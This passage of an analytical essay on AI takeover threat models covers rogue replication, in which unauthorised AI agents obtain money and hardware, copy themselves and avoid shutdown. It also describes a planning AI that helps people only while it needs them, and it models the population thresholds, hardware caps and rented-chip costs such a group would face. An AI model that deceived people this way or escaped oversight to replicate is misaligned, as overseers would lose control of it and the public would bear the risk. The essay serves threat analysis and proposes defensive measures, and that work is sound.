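This protection can weaken as the number of AI systems grows, because each system gets a smaller share of people's limited capacity for repairs. A hardware shortage should slow this by slowing the growth. People may also stop making the effort to tell helpful systems from others, since those who don't bother get many of the same benefits.

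In Lo and Zhao's model, AIs that can't restore themselves at all cannot drive the human population to zero, because the number of AIs falls as the number of people does. That protection disappears once AIs can grow without human help. The model describes which behaviour spreads and does not require AIs to plan. An AI that planned ahead, like Agent-4, could help people for as long as it needed them and then stop.

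The AIs' dependence on people therefore affects the order of steps in a takeover more than it prevents one, because the AIs would have to control production before they could safely do without people. Gaining that control might be slow, since chip factories and power plants take a long time to build. It could also look like ordinary economic growth, with companies and governments voluntarily putting AIs in charge of robots, mines and factories.

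AIs that attacked before they could replace their chips would lose them gradually. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, more than half would still work after six years. Power and cooling would probably fail much sooner unless the AIs could operate and repair them. The AIs would have to restore the chip supply chain before the existing equipment wore out.

### Spread beyond the developer's hardware

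In what METR calls rogue replication, AI agents that no person controls obtain money and computers, run more copies of themselves and avoid shutdown. Unlike the AIs in *AI 2027*, these agents have to find their own hardware.

Frontier models can't run on just any computer. Kimi K3 needs five GB300s just to hold its weights, not counting the memory for each agent's context. An AI with access to a million home computers could act from many places, but it would have hardly anywhere to run a model of that size at a useful speed. Smaller models could run on much more of the world's hardware, but they would be less capable.

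The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tests separate skills that replication would require. Models from early 2025 passed many but not all of the tests. These results are now old, and testing skills separately can't show whether a model could combine them against defenders who respond. Even if an agent replicated once, the population might not grow, because people might shut down copies faster than the agents could add them.

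*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models this balance between additions and losses. It defines a "unit" as an active AI system that can help add more units. Stored copies of the weights don't count, and neither do subagents that work as part of a larger system.

If N units work together on one attempt at a time, and each attempt takes an average time τ, their population changes at the rate

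τ × dN/dt = N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

Here p(N) is the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ is the number of units added per existing unit after a success, and μ is the share of units lost during an attempt. The population grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ. For example, if a success adds one unit for every two that exist, and a tenth of the units are lost in each attempt, the chance of success has to exceed 20%.

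If every unit worked alone, its chance of success would not depend on how many others there were. A population of ten would then grow or shrink at the same percentage rate as one of ten thousand. Collaboration changes this because a larger group can explore more possibilities and share what it finds. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of success rises as

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

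where p₀ is the chance measured for a group of size N₀, and β describes how much collaboration helps. In their example, 16 units succeed 10% of the time and β is 0.035, so doubling the population lowers the chance of failure by only 2.4%. That is still enough to raise the chance of success to 20% at about 463 units. A smaller population shrinks and a larger one grows, even though the individual units are no more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after a zoologist who found that goldfish survive longer in groups.

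The exact threshold means little, because small changes in the inputs move it a long way:

| Assumption | Units needed for growth |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 463 |
| Collaboration helps more (β = 0.069) | 88 |
| Collaboration helps less (β = 0.025) | 1,780 |
| Useful work grows more slowly than the population | 1,714 |
| Losses are 50% higher | 21,000 |

The two other values of β are the highest and lowest that Crawley and Tanaka fitted to OpenAI's results on a software-security benchmark. Those results cover only 1, 4 and 16 agents, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extending the fits to larger groups. They also don't claim that any current population is near a threshold. No one has measured p(N) for replication itself.

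The bottom row suggests that defenders could gain a lot from finding and shutting down unauthorised agents a little faster. The model also implies that a safety test on a few agents can miss a danger that appears with hundreds. Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how their abilities change.

### When usable hardware runs out

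The basic model assumes that computers never become scarce, so a population that passes the threshold keeps growing. Crawley and Tanaka note that if resources were scarce, κ would depend on population size, but they don't work out that case.

A simple way to do so is to let K be the number of units that all accessible hardware could run, and to assume that additions become harder in proportion to how much of it is already in use. Multiplying κ by (1 − N/K) changes the condition for growth to

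p(N) × (1 − N/K) > μ/κ

With the numbers from the basic example, this gives:

| Units the accessible hardware can run | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The population shrinks at every size |
| 100,000 | It grows from about 480 units to 36,000, then stops |
| 1 million | It grows from about 465 units to 460,000, then stops |

In the top row, hardware becomes scarce before collaboration helps enough to offset losses. The cap prevents growth even though it is more than 20 times the original threshold. In the other rows, the cap barely affects how growth starts but determines how far it goes.

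This result depends on how scarcity works. If chips were equally easy to obtain until the last one was taken, a population above 463 would grow to a cap of 10,000. The assumption that each success adds units in proportion to the population also favours growth. If each success instead gave access to one data centre with a fixed number of chips, losses would soon exceed additions, because a larger population would lose more units without gaining more from each success.

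Poor coordination can have a similar effect. In one variant that Crawley and Tanaka examine, the group's useful work peaks at 1,500 units and then falls because of congestion. As a result, the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,610 units. Larger groups could avoid this limit by splitting up or leaving some members idle.

### Rented chips and a developer's fleet

An unauthorised group of AIs that rented 10,000 GB300s could run 10,000 to 50,000 frontier agents, at one to five per chip. At $5 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $440 million a year. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could run roughly as many agents as 510,000 GB300s, or about 51 times as many as the group.

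| Hardware | Frontier agents | Cost per year | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rented GB300s | 100 to 500 | $4.4 million | 0.2 megawatts |
| 1,000 rented GB300s | 1,000 to 5,000 | $44 million | 2.2 megawatts |
| 10,000 rented GB300s | 10,000 to 50,000 | $440 million | 22 megawatts |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 0.5 to 2.6 million | $16.3 billion (2025 spending) | 1.9 gigawatts |

Reaching the threshold of 463 units in the basic example would take only about 90 to 460 chips if each unit were a single agent. A well-funded criminal group could afford that many, so hardware costs would not keep a population below such a threshold. Defenders would have to rely on finding the agents and cutting off their access.

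To match OpenAI's fleet, the group with 10,000 chips would have to grow 51-fold, or double between five and six times. If its agents earned twice their rent, they could pay for each doubling almost immediately, because customers rent chips by the hour. The difficulty would be finding half a million suitable chips that nobody else was using, and then running a gigawatt of hardware without attracting attention. OpenAI could also assign a tenth of its fleet to finding the group, which would put five times as many agents on the search as the group started with.
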